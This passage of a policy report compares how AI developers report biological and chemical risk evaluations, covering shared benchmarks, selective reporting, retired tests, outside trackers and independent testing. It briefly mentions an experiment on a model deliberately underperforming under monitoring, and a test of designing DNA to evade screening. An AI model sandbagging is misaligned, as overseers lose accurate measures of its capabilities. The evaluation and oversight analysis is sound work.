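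| xAI, Grok 4.6 (August 2026) | VCT, WMDP, open-ended ProtocolQA, a LAB-Bench average, BixBench | Biosecurity VCT, BioUseBench, Autointent-Bio | A refusal test, Autointent-Chem; WMDP also has a chemistry part |
| Google, Gemini 4 | Not checked | Not checked | Not checked |
| Meta, newest models | Not checked | Not checked | Not checked |
| Leading Chinese open-weight models | Not checked | Not checked | Not checked |

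Anthropic's most capable model comes in two forms. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), Fable and Mythos are the same underlying model, but Fable has stronger biology and cybersecurity safeguards so that the company can offer it to everyone.

Some of Anthropic's results have no equivalent in question-based tests. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, a commentary on the newest card, Mowshowitz (2026) quotes the results of an exercise in which teams used Mythos 5.2 on a problem about phages, the viruses that infect bacteria. Thirteen of the 16 participants said they couldn't have finished within 16 hours without the model. Graders estimated that reproducing the teams' work without it would have taken 15 working days, compared with 8.4 for the earlier Opus 5.5. These figures can show progress between Claude models, but readers can't compare them with a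 percentage score on VCT.

The number of shared tests depends on the pair of companies, and it has changed since 2025:

| Pair | Shared tests, April to June 2025 | Shared tests, August and September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI and Anthropic | VCT, ProtocolQA | VCT |
| OpenAI and Google | VCT, ProtocolQA | Not checked |
| Anthropic and Google | VCT, ProtocolQA, SeqQA, Cloning Scenarios | Not checked |
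| OpenAI and xAI | None | VCT, ProtocolQA |
| Anthropic and xAI | None | VCT |

The companies used different versions of VCT and ProtocolQA in 2025, so their scores were harder to compare than they appear in the 2025 column. Even so, the tests that OpenAI and Anthropic report now overlap less than they did then. Anthropic reported four parts of LAB-Bench for Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 but lists none of them for Mythos 5.1.

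The Astra card also reports a WMDP score outside its biology section. In the section on monitoring, OpenAI gives a score of 84.8% as the baseline for its experiment on deliberate underperformance. This is hard to compare with xAI's 90.0% for Grok 4.6, because OpenAI used 400 questions and doesn't say which parts of WMDP they came from. OpenAI also doesn't use the score as evidence about biological risk.

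### The one test all three report

On VCT, Astra scored 55.8%, Mythos 5.1 scored 58% and Grok 4.6 scored 67.4%. The gap between Astra and Mythos 5.1 is small enough that the choice of questions could explain it. The answer format xAI used for Grok 4.6 is unknown.

Anthropic's 58% for Mythos 5.1 on VCT may come from an earlier helpful-only version. Anthropic says refusals lowered the results on its tests about known biological weapons, including VCT, so it took several of the scores from that version. It doesn't say whether the VCT score is one of them. Earlier in the same card, it says all the evaluations ran on the final version, which is hard to reconcile with taking scores from an earlier one. If the 58% does come from the helpful-only version, it is fairer to compare it with Astra's accuracy on only the questions Astra answered. OpenAI doesn't publish that figure, but its two published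 scores, 55.8% with refusals counted as wrong and 63.1% with refusals counted as right, imply about 60%. That would put Astra slightly ahead of Mythos 5.1.

Anthropic had also just updated its own software for running VCT, so that newer models could use their reasoning and effort settings. It published the scores of two older models under both versions:

| Model | Old VCT software | New VCT software |
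|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.59 | 0.55 |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 0.56 | 0.59 |

The update changed which of the two models scored higher. Anthropic doesn't consider the differences meaningful, and chance and a new set-up could produce a difference of a few points in either direction. Anthropic published both sets of scores. A developer that published only one could choose whichever made its newest model look stronger, or weaker, and no reader would know.

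OpenAI and Anthropic use similar versions of a second test, a task from the company Dyno Therapeutics about adeno-associated viruses, which are harmless viruses that carry genes into cells for gene therapy. The model has to predict which altered virus shells will assemble properly. OpenAI gives its model web access and 5,000 sequences with known results, and measures how well the model ranks 1,100 others. Anthropic gives its model no internet access and no labelled examples for the sequences under test, and measures how well it separates the shells that assemble from those that don't. The tasks have nearly the same name, but their scores are on different scales and measure different things. A model could do well on OpenAI's version mainly through statistical skill, whereas one of Anthropic's conditions allows only reasoning from what the model already knows about the virus.

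### The thin record on chemistry

Developers usually speak of "chemical and biological" risk as a single category, but nearly all the published tests are about biology. Of the twelve test sets that Reed and colleagues examined in three cards from 2025, counting variants separately, only WMDP had a chemistry part. Google used it for Gemini 2.5 Pro and xAI for Grok 4.1. None of the cards in the table above has a chemistry equivalent of VCT, which is built around practical problems that specialists find hard.

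OpenAI's Astra card includes no chemistry test. OpenAI prioritizes biology because biological threats could be more severe, and it uses the biology results as indicators for the whole biological and chemical category. Greater severity is a good reason to test biology first, but it gives no reason to expect biology scores to show how much a model knows about chemistry.

Substituting biology tests for chemistry tests is safer for some decisions than for others. OpenAI treats Astra as High risk because of its biology scores, and the extra safeguards also cover chemistry, so a mistake about chemistry would matter little. But OpenAI also uses four biology tests to conclude that Astra has not reached the Critical level in either field. A model that was exceptionally good at designing new chemical agents could score poorly on predicting how phages evolve, and these tests would not detect that ability.

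Only three chemists took part in Anthropic's red-teaming exercise, in which specialists try to develop a catastrophic scenario with the model's help and rate its usefulness from 0 to 4. Anthropic reports that two of them found Mythos 5.1 comparable to a knowledgeable expert, which matches level 3 on the scale, while the third gave it 0, meaning no better than textbooks and a simple web search. If the first two did give it 3, the median for chemistry is 3, higher than the biologists' median of 2. Three ratings that far apart can't establish that the model is more useful for chemical weapons than for biological ones, but they hardly support running every automated test on biology.

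Anthropic may be devoting less space to chemistry in its model cards. The card for an earlier model, Mythos Preview, had a separate subsection of about a page on chemical risk evaluations. The Mythos 5.1 card has no such subsection and covers chemistry in its account of the expert exercises.

xAI's most direct chemistry result for Grok 4.6, the perfect score on Autointent-Chem, measures refusals and not knowledge of chemistry.

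### Two counts from 2025

Ho and Berg looked for biological evaluations in the model cards of eight developers in June 2025. They counted a release if the company reported such evaluations and gave at least a line or two on the methods and results. Anthropic reported ten for Claude Opus 4, and OpenAI four for o3 and o4-mini. Google DeepMind reported five for Gemini 2.5 Pro, most of them multiple-choice. Meta said it had tested Llama 4 for chemical, biological and similar risks, but gave almost no details. Ho and Berg found no published information from xAI, Mistral, Alibaba or DeepSeek on whether they had run any biological evaluations, though xAI wrote in a draft policy that it had "examined utilizing" four.

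These totals depend on what counts as one evaluation. Ho and Berg counted the four parts of LAB-Bench as one, and counting them separately would raise Anthropic's total from 10 to 13. The gap between 10 and zero is still informative because it would remain however the evaluations were counted.

xAI published a card within about two months, and it now reports more of the shared tests than OpenAI or Anthropic does. OpenAI's Astra card includes ten of the company's own biological tests, two of which it is retiring. Anthropic's card for Mythos 5.1 has about seven evaluations, using Ho and Berg's counting method. In 2025 Ho and Berg found no clear risk threshold for any individual evaluation from OpenAI, Google DeepMind or Meta, but OpenAI now gives one for each of its ten tests.

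The number of evaluations a company reports doesn't measure how well it describes them. To study the descriptions, Reed and colleagues compared three of the most detailed cards at the time, OpenAI's for o3, Anthropic's for Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's for Gemini 2.5 Pro, with STREAM, the 2025 checklist for reporting such tests. STREAM has 28 criteria, but some are alternatives, such as one set for human graders and another for AI graders, so at most 23 can apply to a single evaluation.

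For most evaluations, two of the three researchers independently judged whether the card satisfied each criterion fully, partly or not at all. All three then discussed the judgements and settled disagreements, in a few cases by majority vote. They sent the results to the companies' safety teams for comment before finalising them. If a company had left out a detail for security reasons, the researchers accepted a public assurance from a third party instead.

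Of the 23 criteria, eight were fully met by at least one evaluation in a card, and another eight were only partly met. No card met the other seven even partly, including giving an example question, describing the elicitation in full, and stating what evidence would have led the company to a different conclusion.

The figure of 16 is flattering because it combines the best parts of all three cards. For a single evaluation, the highest totals of fully or partly met criteria were much lower:

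| Card | Most criteria met for any one evaluation |
|---|---|
| OpenAI, o3 | 11 of 20 |
| Anthropic, Claude Opus 4 | 11 of 23 |
| Google DeepMind, Gemini 2.5 Pro | 5 of 19 |

The companies also left different things out of their VCT results. Google DeepMind gave confidence intervals but no human score, while OpenAI and Anthropic gave a human score but no labelled confidence intervals.

Reed and colleagues acknowledge that their judgements are partly subjective and that three cards from one spring may not represent the industry, or even the same companies today. Only one of the three researchers made the initial assessment of the Gemini card. All three had helped write STREAM, so they were judging the cards by their own idea of a good report. These limitations cast little doubt on the broad result, because it is easy to check whether a card includes an example question.

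At least one of the seven gaps remained in November 2026. Anthropic has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. CB-1 covers models that could help people with basic technical training make known weapons, and CB-2 covers models that could replace the rare specialists needed to develop new ones. Anthropic sets benchmarks of "notable capability" for its two automated CB-2 tests, and Mythos 5.1 exceeded at least one benchmark on each. The company still judged the model below CB-2, mainly because the experts found its ideas unoriginal and its judgement poor.

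That may well be the right decision. *Review of the CB risk determination*, an outside assessment posted on the forum LessWrong, agrees with it but objects that it depends too heavily on the opinions of possibly fewer than ten experts. Mowshowitz also agrees with Anthropic's decision on Mythos 5.2, but complains that readers don't know how much higher the numbers would have had to be to change it.

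A limitation that matters more for comparing companies is that STREAM's checklist covers only how well a card describes the tests in it. A company could satisfy every criterion for five tests and leave out a sixth that went badly.

### What selective reporting means

Leaving out a result is selective reporting only if the decision depended on the result. Suppose a developer has run a test on a model. Let x be the score, let z be everything the developer knew about the test before seeing the score (such as its cost, its quality and how dangerous its contents are), and let d = 1 if the developer publishes the score. Reporting is selective when

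P(d = 1 | x, z) ≠ P(d = 1 | z)

In words, two tests that looked equally worth publishing beforehand have different chances of publication because of how the model scored.

Selective publication can have a large effect even if every published number is correct. For example, a model exactly at a danger threshold might have a 50% chance of scoring below it on any one test. A company that commits to one test in advance will publish a score below the threshold half the time. A company that runs four independent tests and publishes only the most reassuring result will publish a score below the threshold 1 − 0.5⁴ ≈ 94% of the time.

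A result may also be missing because the company never ran the test or because it left the result out under a rule it set beforehand, and these cases can look the same from outside. Anthropic states that it may skip expensive studies with human participants for models that aren't at the frontier, because the results would be unlikely to change its risk assessment. Omissions like these leave a gap in the record, but they don't make the remaining results look better than the missing ones would have.

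Late publication is a problem even if a company eventually publishes everything, because a result that appears a month after release can't help anyone decide whether to use the model during that month.

Companies also withhold details that could help an attacker. This is a good reason to withhold the questions and the model's answers, but rarely the score. Ho and Berg give an example from the Claude Opus 4 card. Anthropic set a danger threshold at five times the score of people using only the internet. Those people scored 25%, so the threshold was 125%, but Anthropic didn't say in the card whether scores could exceed 100%. Publishing the range of possible scores would have helped readers without helping anyone build a weapon.

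Retiring a saturated test is the hardest case to classify, because the company drops the test in response to scores, which have become too high to be informative. But if the company announced the decision before it tested its next model, that model's score can't have influenced the decision.

### Tests on their way out

OpenAI is retiring its protein-binding and DNA-design tests, and has published Astra's results on both a final time. Astra scored 0.0% against a threshold of 30% and 11.3% against a threshold of 90%. Both scores are well below the threshold, so a company trying to make its model look safe would have wanted to keep these tests. OpenAI says it was already working on replacements before it began testing Astra. Its stated reasons for retiring the tests are convincing, since one gave away a hint about the answer and the other relied on a computer model's predictions instead of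 laboratory measurements.

OpenAI's plans for its four High-level tests need more scrutiny. It may retire two of them, the tacit-knowledge test and TroubleshootingBench, as saturated, and Astra is above the threshold on both. If OpenAI drops them, only VCT and open-ended ProtocolQA will remain, and a model with the same scores as Astra would exceed one threshold out of two instead of three out of four.

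A policy of dropping tests that models pass and keeping tests that they fail will always make the remaining set look more reassuring, even if each retirement is sensible on its own and no one hides anything. OpenAI can avoid this by replacing the old tests with harder ones on the same skills, or by continuing to count a retired test as passed. The effect doesn't matter for Astra, which OpenAI already treats as High risk.

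Anthropic plans to stop reporting a SecureBio test in which the model must design DNA fragments that would get past DNA sellers' screening. Mythos 5.1 met all five grading criteria for only one of the ten viruses, and even the "low concern" level requires all ten. This was the only automated biology test on which the model missed Anthropic's benchmark. Without it, every automated result in the card would look worrying.

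Anthropic has said in several cards that it doubts the test's results predict working viruses. Its doubts seem reasonable, because the automatic grader can reject designs that might work and pass designs that would not. SecureBio tested OpenAI's models on Advanced Screening Evasion, which appears to be a related test, and Astra set a record on it. Outsiders are therefore about to lose the closest thing to a shared test for comparing the two companies on this skill.

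Anthropic also changed which numbers it reports for its RNA-design task. It used to give the score of the model's best design and the model's accuracy in predicting all the test sequences. It switched to the score of the typical design and the accuracy on the top 5% of sequences after finding that these separated recent models better. Choosing a measure after seeing the results could lead to selective reporting, but Anthropic explained the change and continued to apply its danger benchmarks to the original measures, so the new ones couldn't lower the apparent risk.

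### Late, missing and corrected results from xAI

xAI released Grok 4 in July 2025 and dated its model card August. People could use the model for weeks before they could read its results on hazardous knowledge. This was late publication. It would have been selective if xAI had delayed the card because of what the results showed, but the scores it eventually published don't suggest an attempt to hide anything. They included the VCT results that the company called superhuman.

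The Grok 4 card also included a score on BioLP-Bench, which tests whether a model can find the fatal mistake in a laboratory procedure, but the April 2026 card for Grok 4.20 did not. xAI may have stopped using the test, or it may have tested Grok 4.20 and left the score out.

Saturation is one possible reason. The four models in the *Code World Model* report scored well below the graduate students, so the test was not too easy for every model, but those models may have been much weaker than Grok 4.20. Another possible reason is that the test needs an AI grader, which makes it more trouble to run than a multiple-choice test. xAI could also have had a motive to hide a high score, which would have raised questions about safety, or a low one, which would have suggested that the new model was worse than the old one at practical biology. Because either result could have given xAI a motive, the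 motive is not evidence of what happened.

xAI's July card for Grok 4.5 no longer gave a separate score for FigQA, a test on which Grok 4.20 had improved greatly. The card also dropped the human scores. xAI gave no reason for either change, though both could simply have been made to shorten the table.

In a later Grok model card, the company corrected an error in refusal results it had published earlier. Voluntary corrections are good evidence against deliberate concealment, particularly if they make the company's model look worse. But they could also be selective, if a company only looked for errors in results that made its model look bad.

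A dated list of changes lets readers check whether a company has altered its published results. OpenAI has one at the top of the Astra card. Entries from the month after release record that a wrong setting had affected the model's results on a health test and that the company had changed how it described several alignment tests. The list shows no changes to the biology scores. Anthropic's card for Mythos 5 also has a dated log of corrections. When a company replaces a number without a note, as xAI did with Grok 4.5's score on DeepSearchQA, only readers who kept the old card will notice.

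### Whether incentives lead to selection

The general argument for suspecting developers doesn't depend on any of these cases. It has four premises:

1. A developer has more results than it publishes.
2. It benefits if the published results point in a particular direction.
3. It can decide what to publish after seeing the results.
4. Outsiders can't tell what it left out.

If all four are true, published results will probably look better for the company than the full set would.

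There is good evidence that developers have some unpublished results. Anthropic runs its evaluations on several versions of a model during training and mainly publishes results for the later ones. OpenAI tries various prompts and tools without listing a score for each. It is much less clear that either company runs whole tests without reporting them.

The premise about benefits is the weakest. Ho and Berg make the usual argument that companies have a reason to underreport dangerous abilities or test for them poorly, because high scores bring extra safety work. A low score can let a company avoid release delays and filters that annoy customers.

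Developers can also benefit from publishing high scores. Laboratory skill is a selling point, and Anthropic advertises Fable 5.2 as setting a new standard in the sciences. A company may also want to justify caution, as Anthropic did when it applied stricter protections to Claude Opus 4. Anthropic went further in its card for Mythos 5, saying that without safeguards the model "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors", so it was not trying only to look harmless.

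The benefit of a low score also depends on how close the model is to a threshold. OpenAI already treats Astra as High risk, and Anthropic already treats its recent models as if they had CB-1 capabilities, so neither would avoid any safeguards by publishing a lower VCT score. Anthropic says that once the matching protections are in place, it may spend less time discussing whether a model has crossed a threshold.

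Developers have the strongest incentive to make their models look less capable at the next level up (Critical or CB-2), where they would face new and more expensive requirements. The tests for those levels are mostly private, new and different at each company, so outsiders would have the least chance of noticing selective reporting there.

xAI is in a different position, because it argues that Grok 4.6 falls below its thresholds for dual-use knowledge. It therefore has more to gain from low scores on ordinary tests than OpenAI or Anthropic has. But its VCT score is the highest of the three, which is the opposite of what the simple version of the argument predicts. Someone could reply that xAI prefers to look both clever and safe, and that high knowledge scores together with perfect refusal scores fit that aim. They do, but they would also fit an honest report on a knowledgeable model that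 refuses reliably.

Developers write their own cards, so they could choose which results to publish after seeing them. Fixing a threshold in advance removes some of that freedom. OpenAI surveyed 14 outside experts to help set the thresholds for its three new Critical-level tests. It doesn't say whether it set the final thresholds before it saw Astra's scores, and it expects to change both the methods and the thresholds as it learns more. Some of this is unavoidable with new tests, but readers have to trust the company about which came first.

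Outside testing makes omissions easier to notice at some companies than at others. SecureBio publishes an account of its tests on some OpenAI models, so OpenAI would risk embarrassment if it quoted only the favorable results. In the Astra card, OpenAI quoted both SecureBio's record scores on VCT and VCT-v2 and the lower score on World Class Bio. *Review of the CB risk determination* found no sign of a similar outside assessment of chemical and biological risk for Mythos 5.1, although Anthropic had given outside groups a near-final version to test for other risks.

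The argument is a good reason for readers to want more information, but they can't use it to predict the direction of the bias well enough to correct a published score.

### Evidence that would settle it

Proving selective reporting would require evidence that a company left a result unpublished because of the result itself. Internal records or a statement from an employee could provide that evidence. So could a list of planned tests that the company had published or given to a third party before testing began, if the finished card left out the tests that went badly.

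A pattern across many cards could also count as evidence. If developers were holding back results above a threshold, the published ones might cluster just below it. Astra's scores on the four current Critical-level tests show no such cluster:

| Test | Astra's better score | Threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Virus-shell packaging (higher is better) | 0.528 | 0.600 |
| Effects of mutations on a protein (higher is better) | 0.40 | 0.60 |
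| Coronavirus entry into cells (higher is better) | 0.45 | 0.75 |
| Phage evolution (lower is better) | 12.58 | 9.40 |

The Anthropic result closest to a threshold is just above it. Mythos 5.1 scored 0.81 on one of the company's long virology tasks, where the threshold for notable capability is 0.80. A handful of scores can't rule out that Anthropic left out more worrying results, but there is no sign here that it did.

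Outsiders could also rerun the tests that a company has dropped. If the company's choices had nothing to do with the results, about half of the missing scores should be less favourable than the previous scores on the same tests. If all of them were less favourable, that would be suspicious only if the company had dropped enough tests. It would happen by chance about 6% of the time with four dropped tests and about 3% with five. xAI has dropped two, BioLP-Bench and FigQA, which is too few for this method to work even if both scores turned out to be less favourable.

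No published evidence shows that any of these developers left out a biological or chemical result because of what it revealed. Such evidence would mostly be in the companies' own files, so its absence is limited reassurance. An outsider could narrow down the BioLP-Bench question by running the test on Grok 4 and Grok 4.20 with the same grader. A large difference between their scores would make the omission look worse, though only xAI knows whether it had seen the score when it wrote the card.

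## What outside trackers and evaluators can compare

Outsiders rarely rerun tests, because testing many models takes money, access to the questions and people who can interpret the answers. Most public comparisons instead reuse existing scores, which some websites copy from model cards and papers into one table. Other organisations grade how well companies test and report. A few evaluators test models from several companies on the same questions, and their results are the best available evidence for comparing the models' knowledge.

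### Trackers that copy scores

In June 2025, Ho and Berg charted model scores on eleven biology and chemistry question sets. They used a single source for five sets, including VCT, and combined two or three sources for the other six. Their WMDP-Bio data, for example, came from two separate studies and Google's model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro. When a chart combines sources, scores can rise because newer models are better or because the newer scores came from a tester who used different prompts.

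Ho and Berg used the chart to argue that models had rapidly reached the top of most of these tests. That conclusion is safe because most models scored below the human experts in early 2023 and clearly above them two years later, and a change of prompt is unlikely to explain such a large rise on so many tests. The chart is much weaker evidence that one company's model was a few points better than another's.

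Ho and Berg handled the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT) well. They took every score from SecureBio's own paper, so they avoided mixing in OpenAI's 59% for o3, which came from the easier version. Anthropic had called VCT saturated because Claude Opus 4 beat the experts. Ho and Berg disagreed because the highest score they found, o3's 43.8%, was far from perfect, and flawed questions were very unlikely to account for the rest. They were right, as SecureBio has since measured scores as high as 57.8%.

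TakeOverBench's *Biological weapons development*, a page on a website that tracks dangerous AI capabilities, lists VCT scores for ten models, from 19% for GPT-4o to 48% for Claude Opus 4.5. It cites only SecureBio's April 2025 paper, but four of the ten models came out after that, so readers can't tell where to check their scores. Those scores may well be correct, and the page's scores for o3 and o1 match SecureBio's. The page also carried a notice that it had not been updated for four months. It had no entry for any GPT-5 model or for Gemini 3.1 Pro, the first model to outscore every expert in SecureBio's comparison.

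Even if all ten scores came from identical tests, most of the ranking would be uncertain. When two models answer the same 322 questions, the difference between their scores probably has a standard error of two to three points, so a gap needs to be about five points to be statistically significant. The only neighbours in the table that far apart are GPT-4.5 Preview at 28% and GPT-4o at 19%. The table is good evidence that Claude Opus 4.5 beats o1, which is 13 points lower, but not that it beats o3, which is four points lower.

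BenchLM, another website that collects scores, listed only two models in its VCT table in August 2026, both versions of Grok. Grok therefore ranked first, though OpenAI had published VCT scores for its own models. Rankings in a table this short mostly reflect whose scores the website has collected.

Copying a score into a tracker also removes the notes needed to interpret it. A developer may explain in its card that it used text-only questions or switched off the safeguards, but a tracker usually has room for only one number per model. Trackers are useful for finding published scores and seeing large changes over several years. A reader who wants to compare two current models has to check the original cards.

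### Indexes that grade reporting

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) grades nine AI companies on their safety practices. The institute is a non-profit that campaigns to reduce large-scale risks from technology. The index's fourth edition, published in July 2026, uses evidence collected up to 3 June.

The index has 37 indicators in six areas. Dangerous-capability testing is one of six indicators in the Risk Assessment area. The others are how clearly a company explains its elicitation, whether it runs trials with human participants, whether outsiders review its evaluations, whether outsiders test its models before release, and whether it pays people who find flaws in its safeguards.

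The institute's staff summarised which biology and chemistry tests each company ran on its chosen model, what methods it described and what it concluded. They did the same for cyberattacks, AI research, deception and manipulation. Members of a panel of seven outside experts then read the summaries and gave each company one letter grade for the whole area. The institute set no weights for the indicators and averaged the panel's grades.

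| Company | Risk Assessment grade, July 2026 |
|---|---|
| Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind | C+ |
| Meta | D+ |
| xAI | D- |
| Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek, Mistral, Z.ai | F |

These grades don't rank models by danger. A company could get an A for testing a very capable model thoroughly, while one with a weak model would get an F if it ran no tests. The grades also cover more than biology. The panel marked xAI down partly for publishing nothing on whether its model can do AI research, which has no bearing on the model's VCT score.

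The grades also depend on which model the institute chose. It assessed xAI on Grok 4.1, from November 2025, although xAI had published a card for Grok 4.20 in April 2026. It assessed OpenAI on GPT-5.5, which OpenAI had replaced by the time the index came out. Small differences in grade also mean little. If four experts graded an area and one of them changed a C to a B, the average would rise by 0.25, nearly the full gap between a C and a C+.

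The Future of Life Institute acknowledges a more serious limitation, which is that it can't verify companies' reports and has to assume they are true. It also can't always distinguish a company that tests poorly from one that tests well and says little about it. The elicitation indicator, for example, measures how clearly a company explains its methods, so a company could do excellent work in private and still get a low mark.

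A broad label can hide large differences in detail. In an earlier grading sheet, from 2025, the Future of Life Institute described both OpenAI's o3 card and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro card as having a "moderate level of detail" on biology and chemistry. When Reed and colleagues checked the same two cards against the STREAM checklist, OpenAI's best-described test met more than twice as many criteria as Google's. A checklist takes longer to apply, but it shows which details are missing.

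Still, an index covers companies that a table of scores leaves out. In its 2026 summaries, the institute found no biology or chemistry tests for the models it chose from DeepSeek, Alibaba Cloud and Mistral, and no details of any such tests for Z.ai's model. It also recorded that Google had changed Gemini 3.1 Pro after the final round of safety tests and had described the changes, which matters to anyone using Google's scores.

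### How SecureBio tests models from many companies

SecureBio gives models from many companies the same questions under the same scoring rule, and runs its question tests at least ten times. In April 2026, it also gave every model the same tools and basic harness in ABC-Bench, its set of practical biosecurity tasks.

SecureBio also reports the share of human experts that each model outscored, which is easier to interpret than a raw score. But SecureBio placed Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5 at the 100th percentile on VCT, and OpenAI's earlier models had already reached it on three other SecureBio question tests. Since the percentile can't go any higher, only the raw score can now show whether a newer model is better on these tests.

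Expert baselines are also less complete for practical tasks. ABLE, SecureBio's protein-design test, has nine tasks, and only three have an expert baseline.

Before release, the developer decides which checkpoints SecureBio can test, for how long, and with which safeguards. SecureBio asks for versions without filters or safety training, but developers don't have to provide them. For GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI gave SecureBio a helpful-only version and advice on getting the best results, but SecureBio chose the methods itself.

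SecureBio controls the analysis and publishes its own reports. In a statement of its principles, SecureBio says developers see a report before publication and can ask it to remove confidential business information, but can't remove results because they are unfavourable. SecureBio also withholds details that could help an attacker, and promises to disclose when such cuts affect its conclusions.

The Future of Life Institute argues that payments from developers limit the independence of outside testing, and names OpenAI and Google DeepMind as companies that offer such payments. SecureBio asks some companies to cover the cost of an assessment and takes no money for other assessments. It discloses which arrangement applies and doesn't accept funding that depends on the results.

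SecureBio also has non-financial ties to developers. OpenAI uses SecureBio's questions in its own tests, and xAI's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2025) describes an internal set of biology and chemistry questions that the company built with SecureBio's help. SecureBio also depends on developers' goodwill for early access, so it has a reason not to offend them. There is no sign that this has softened its results. It reported that GPT-5.6 Sol refused only 66% of high-risk prompts and noted in the same passage that the best models refuse more than 90%.

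SecureBio can't test every model under the same conditions, even when it uses the same questions. When a developer cooperates, SecureBio can test the model without its filters and with the developer's advice on how to run it. When SecureBio has access only to the public service, the filters stay on, and a cautious model may refuse to answer much of the test.

Different safeguards also make it hard to compare models through expert conversations. Three SecureBio scientists spent about 22 hours questioning the two GPT-5.5 checkpoints, and had trouble comparing them directly with GPT-5.4 for this reason. Open-weight models, whose files anyone can download, are easier to compare because a tester can run them without a company's filter and repeat the test years later.

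Even with these exceptions, SecureBio's results are much better for comparing models than developers' published scores. The comparisons are most reliable between models that refused few questions and that SecureBio tested with similar access.

### Other evaluators

Some evaluators cover more companies than SecureBio's pre-release work does, and some test a different skill. xAI's *Biosecurity at the frontier* (2026) presents results that LatchBio published on 1 September for Grok 4.6 and competing models. One LatchBio test mixes routine biology tasks with 46 dangerous ones that look like ordinary research, with the danger hidden in a data file or behind a misleading label.

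Grok 4.6 refused 59.2% of the dangerous tasks and completed 64.8% of the routine ones. It was the only model above 50% on both. With only 46 dangerous tasks, the standard error of the refusal rate could be as large as seven points, so Grok's true rate may be below 50%. A company is more likely to write about an outside test on which its model scored best.

Grok 4.6 refused 100% of the dangerous biology requests in xAI's internal set, but only about 59% of LatchBio's disguised ones. Both figures can be accurate, because a model that recognises an openly dangerous request may miss a disguised one. Readers could not have learned the size of this difference from xAI's model card alone.

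The Center for AI Safety, which helped create WMDP, runs a dashboard of AI test results. According to the Future of Life Institute, the dashboard's safety tests cover behaviour such as resisting misuse, refusing when appropriate and staying honest under pressure. The institute uses these tests in its grades for current harms, not in those for dangerous-capability testing. The tests can help readers compare how models behave, but don't measure their knowledge of virology.

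RAND, a research organisation, has tested a much wider range of models. Ho and Berg counted three RAND studies of biological risk between late 2023 and June 2025, which together covered more than 30 language models. Studies on this scale are good for showing trends across the industry, but they appear too rarely to help with decisions about newly released models.

Governments have published less that outsiders can use to compare models. The UK AI Security Institute tested five models from major companies in May 2024 but didn't name them. By June 2025, Ho and Berg had found only two named models, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1, in the published evaluations of the British and American government institutes. Results for unnamed models can show that some models in the industry have dangerous knowledge, but they can't help a customer or regulator choose between two products.

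More recent government test results often reach the public through the developer. OpenAI's card for GPT-5.5 includes biology testing by the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The British institute's tests in the cards for GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 cover cyberattacks, according to the Future of Life Institute's summary. Readers could compare models more easily if a government published the results of one biology test for every major model, by name, than they can from many separate summaries in company cards.

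### Why few people can check a VCT score

Anyone can download WMDP, run it on a public model and see whether a company's score is roughly right. But because the test is public, models may have trained on its questions and answers. VCT's makers restrict access to its questions, so models are less likely to have trained on them, but few people can check a score.

Developers can have access to restricted tests. In its card for Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic described VCT as "shared across major labs via the Frontier Model Forum", an industry body, in a passage that TakeOverBench quotes. A company that runs and scores VCT itself presumably has the answers too.

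SecureBio has stricter rules for the tests it runs on developers' behalf. It doesn't share the answers, and it reports only overall scores so that a company can't work out which questions its model got wrong. Its tests also contain canary strings, unusual pieces of text that make it possible to find leaked copies. SecureBio forbids companies to train on any of its material.

SecureBio also keeps some questions entirely to itself and regularly compares models' scores on these and on the questions it shares. A model that had memorised the shared questions should do noticeably worse on the private ones. But the check can detect only a large difference unless the private set is big. Suppose that it has 100 questions, the shared set has 322, and a model scores about 50% on each. The standard error of the difference is

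√(0.25 / 322 + 0.25 / 100) ≈ 0.057

so only a gap of more than about eleven points would stand out. A model could gain five or ten points from leaked questions without anyone being sure.

These restrictions matter most for Grok 4.6's unusually high score of 67.4%. SecureBio and any developer that has the questions could rerun the test, but an independent researcher without them can't. If Grok scored close to 67% even through the public service, with its safeguards on, the format would no longer be a serious reason to doubt the published score. A much lower score would be harder to interpret, because it could come from refusals.

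xAI could also have tested competitors' models with its own version of VCT. Its Grok 4.6 card has charts comparing Grok with OpenAI's and Anthropic's models on coding, office work and cybersecurity, but its biology and chemistry tables contain only Grok. There is a reasonable explanation. For one test of hacking ability, xAI took competitors' scores from their own cards where it could, because their safeguards would otherwise have lowered the results. The same would be true of a biology test. But Gemini 2.5 Pro refused few biology questions, and xAI could have run it on VCT as a reference point. SecureBio's score for that model is 38%, according to TakeOverBench, so a much higher score on xAI's version would have shown that the version was easier.

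### How developers interpret similar scores

Even a better comparison of scores wouldn't show which model is more dangerous. Developers judge that using their written safety policies, also called safety frameworks. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists twelve companies with such policies. Most of the policies describe dangerous levels of ability, called capability thresholds, to compare with test results.

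Several of these thresholds sound alike. Ho and Berg noted in 2025 that the first serious threshold at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind was in each case about significantly helping people with limited resources and a moderate scientific background. The companies have nevertheless reached different conclusions about models with similar VCT results:

| Developer and model | VCT result | Developer's conclusion |
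|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, GPT-5.5 | 52.0%, above every expert (SecureBio) | High risk, below Critical |
| Google, Gemini 3.1 Pro | Above every expert (SecureBio) | Below the first threshold |
| Anthropic, Claude Mythos 5.1 | 58% (Anthropic) | Treated as having CB-1 abilities, below CB-2 |
| xAI, Grok 4.6 | 67.4% (xAI) | Below its thresholds for dual-use knowledge |

The first two rows are the most useful because SecureBio tested both models. Both outscored all the virologists, so a difference in VCT scores can't explain why OpenAI applied its High classification while Google decided that its model hadn't reached even the alert level, an early warning that comes before the threshold.

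According to the Future of Life Institute, Google based its decision on question tests, open-ended questions, attempts by experts to get dangerous help, and early results from a laboratory trial that included its older model Gemini 2.5 Pro. Google concluded that Gemini 3.1 Pro gives accurate and actionable information, but that its instructions for critical stages aren't new or complete enough to help an attacker significantly. This conclusion may be correct, since troubleshooting an experiment is only part of what an attacker would need.

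OpenAI published a threshold of 31% for VCT, so its classification is easy to check. GPT-5.5 scored 52%, far enough above the threshold that no reasonable correction for format or chance would bring it below.

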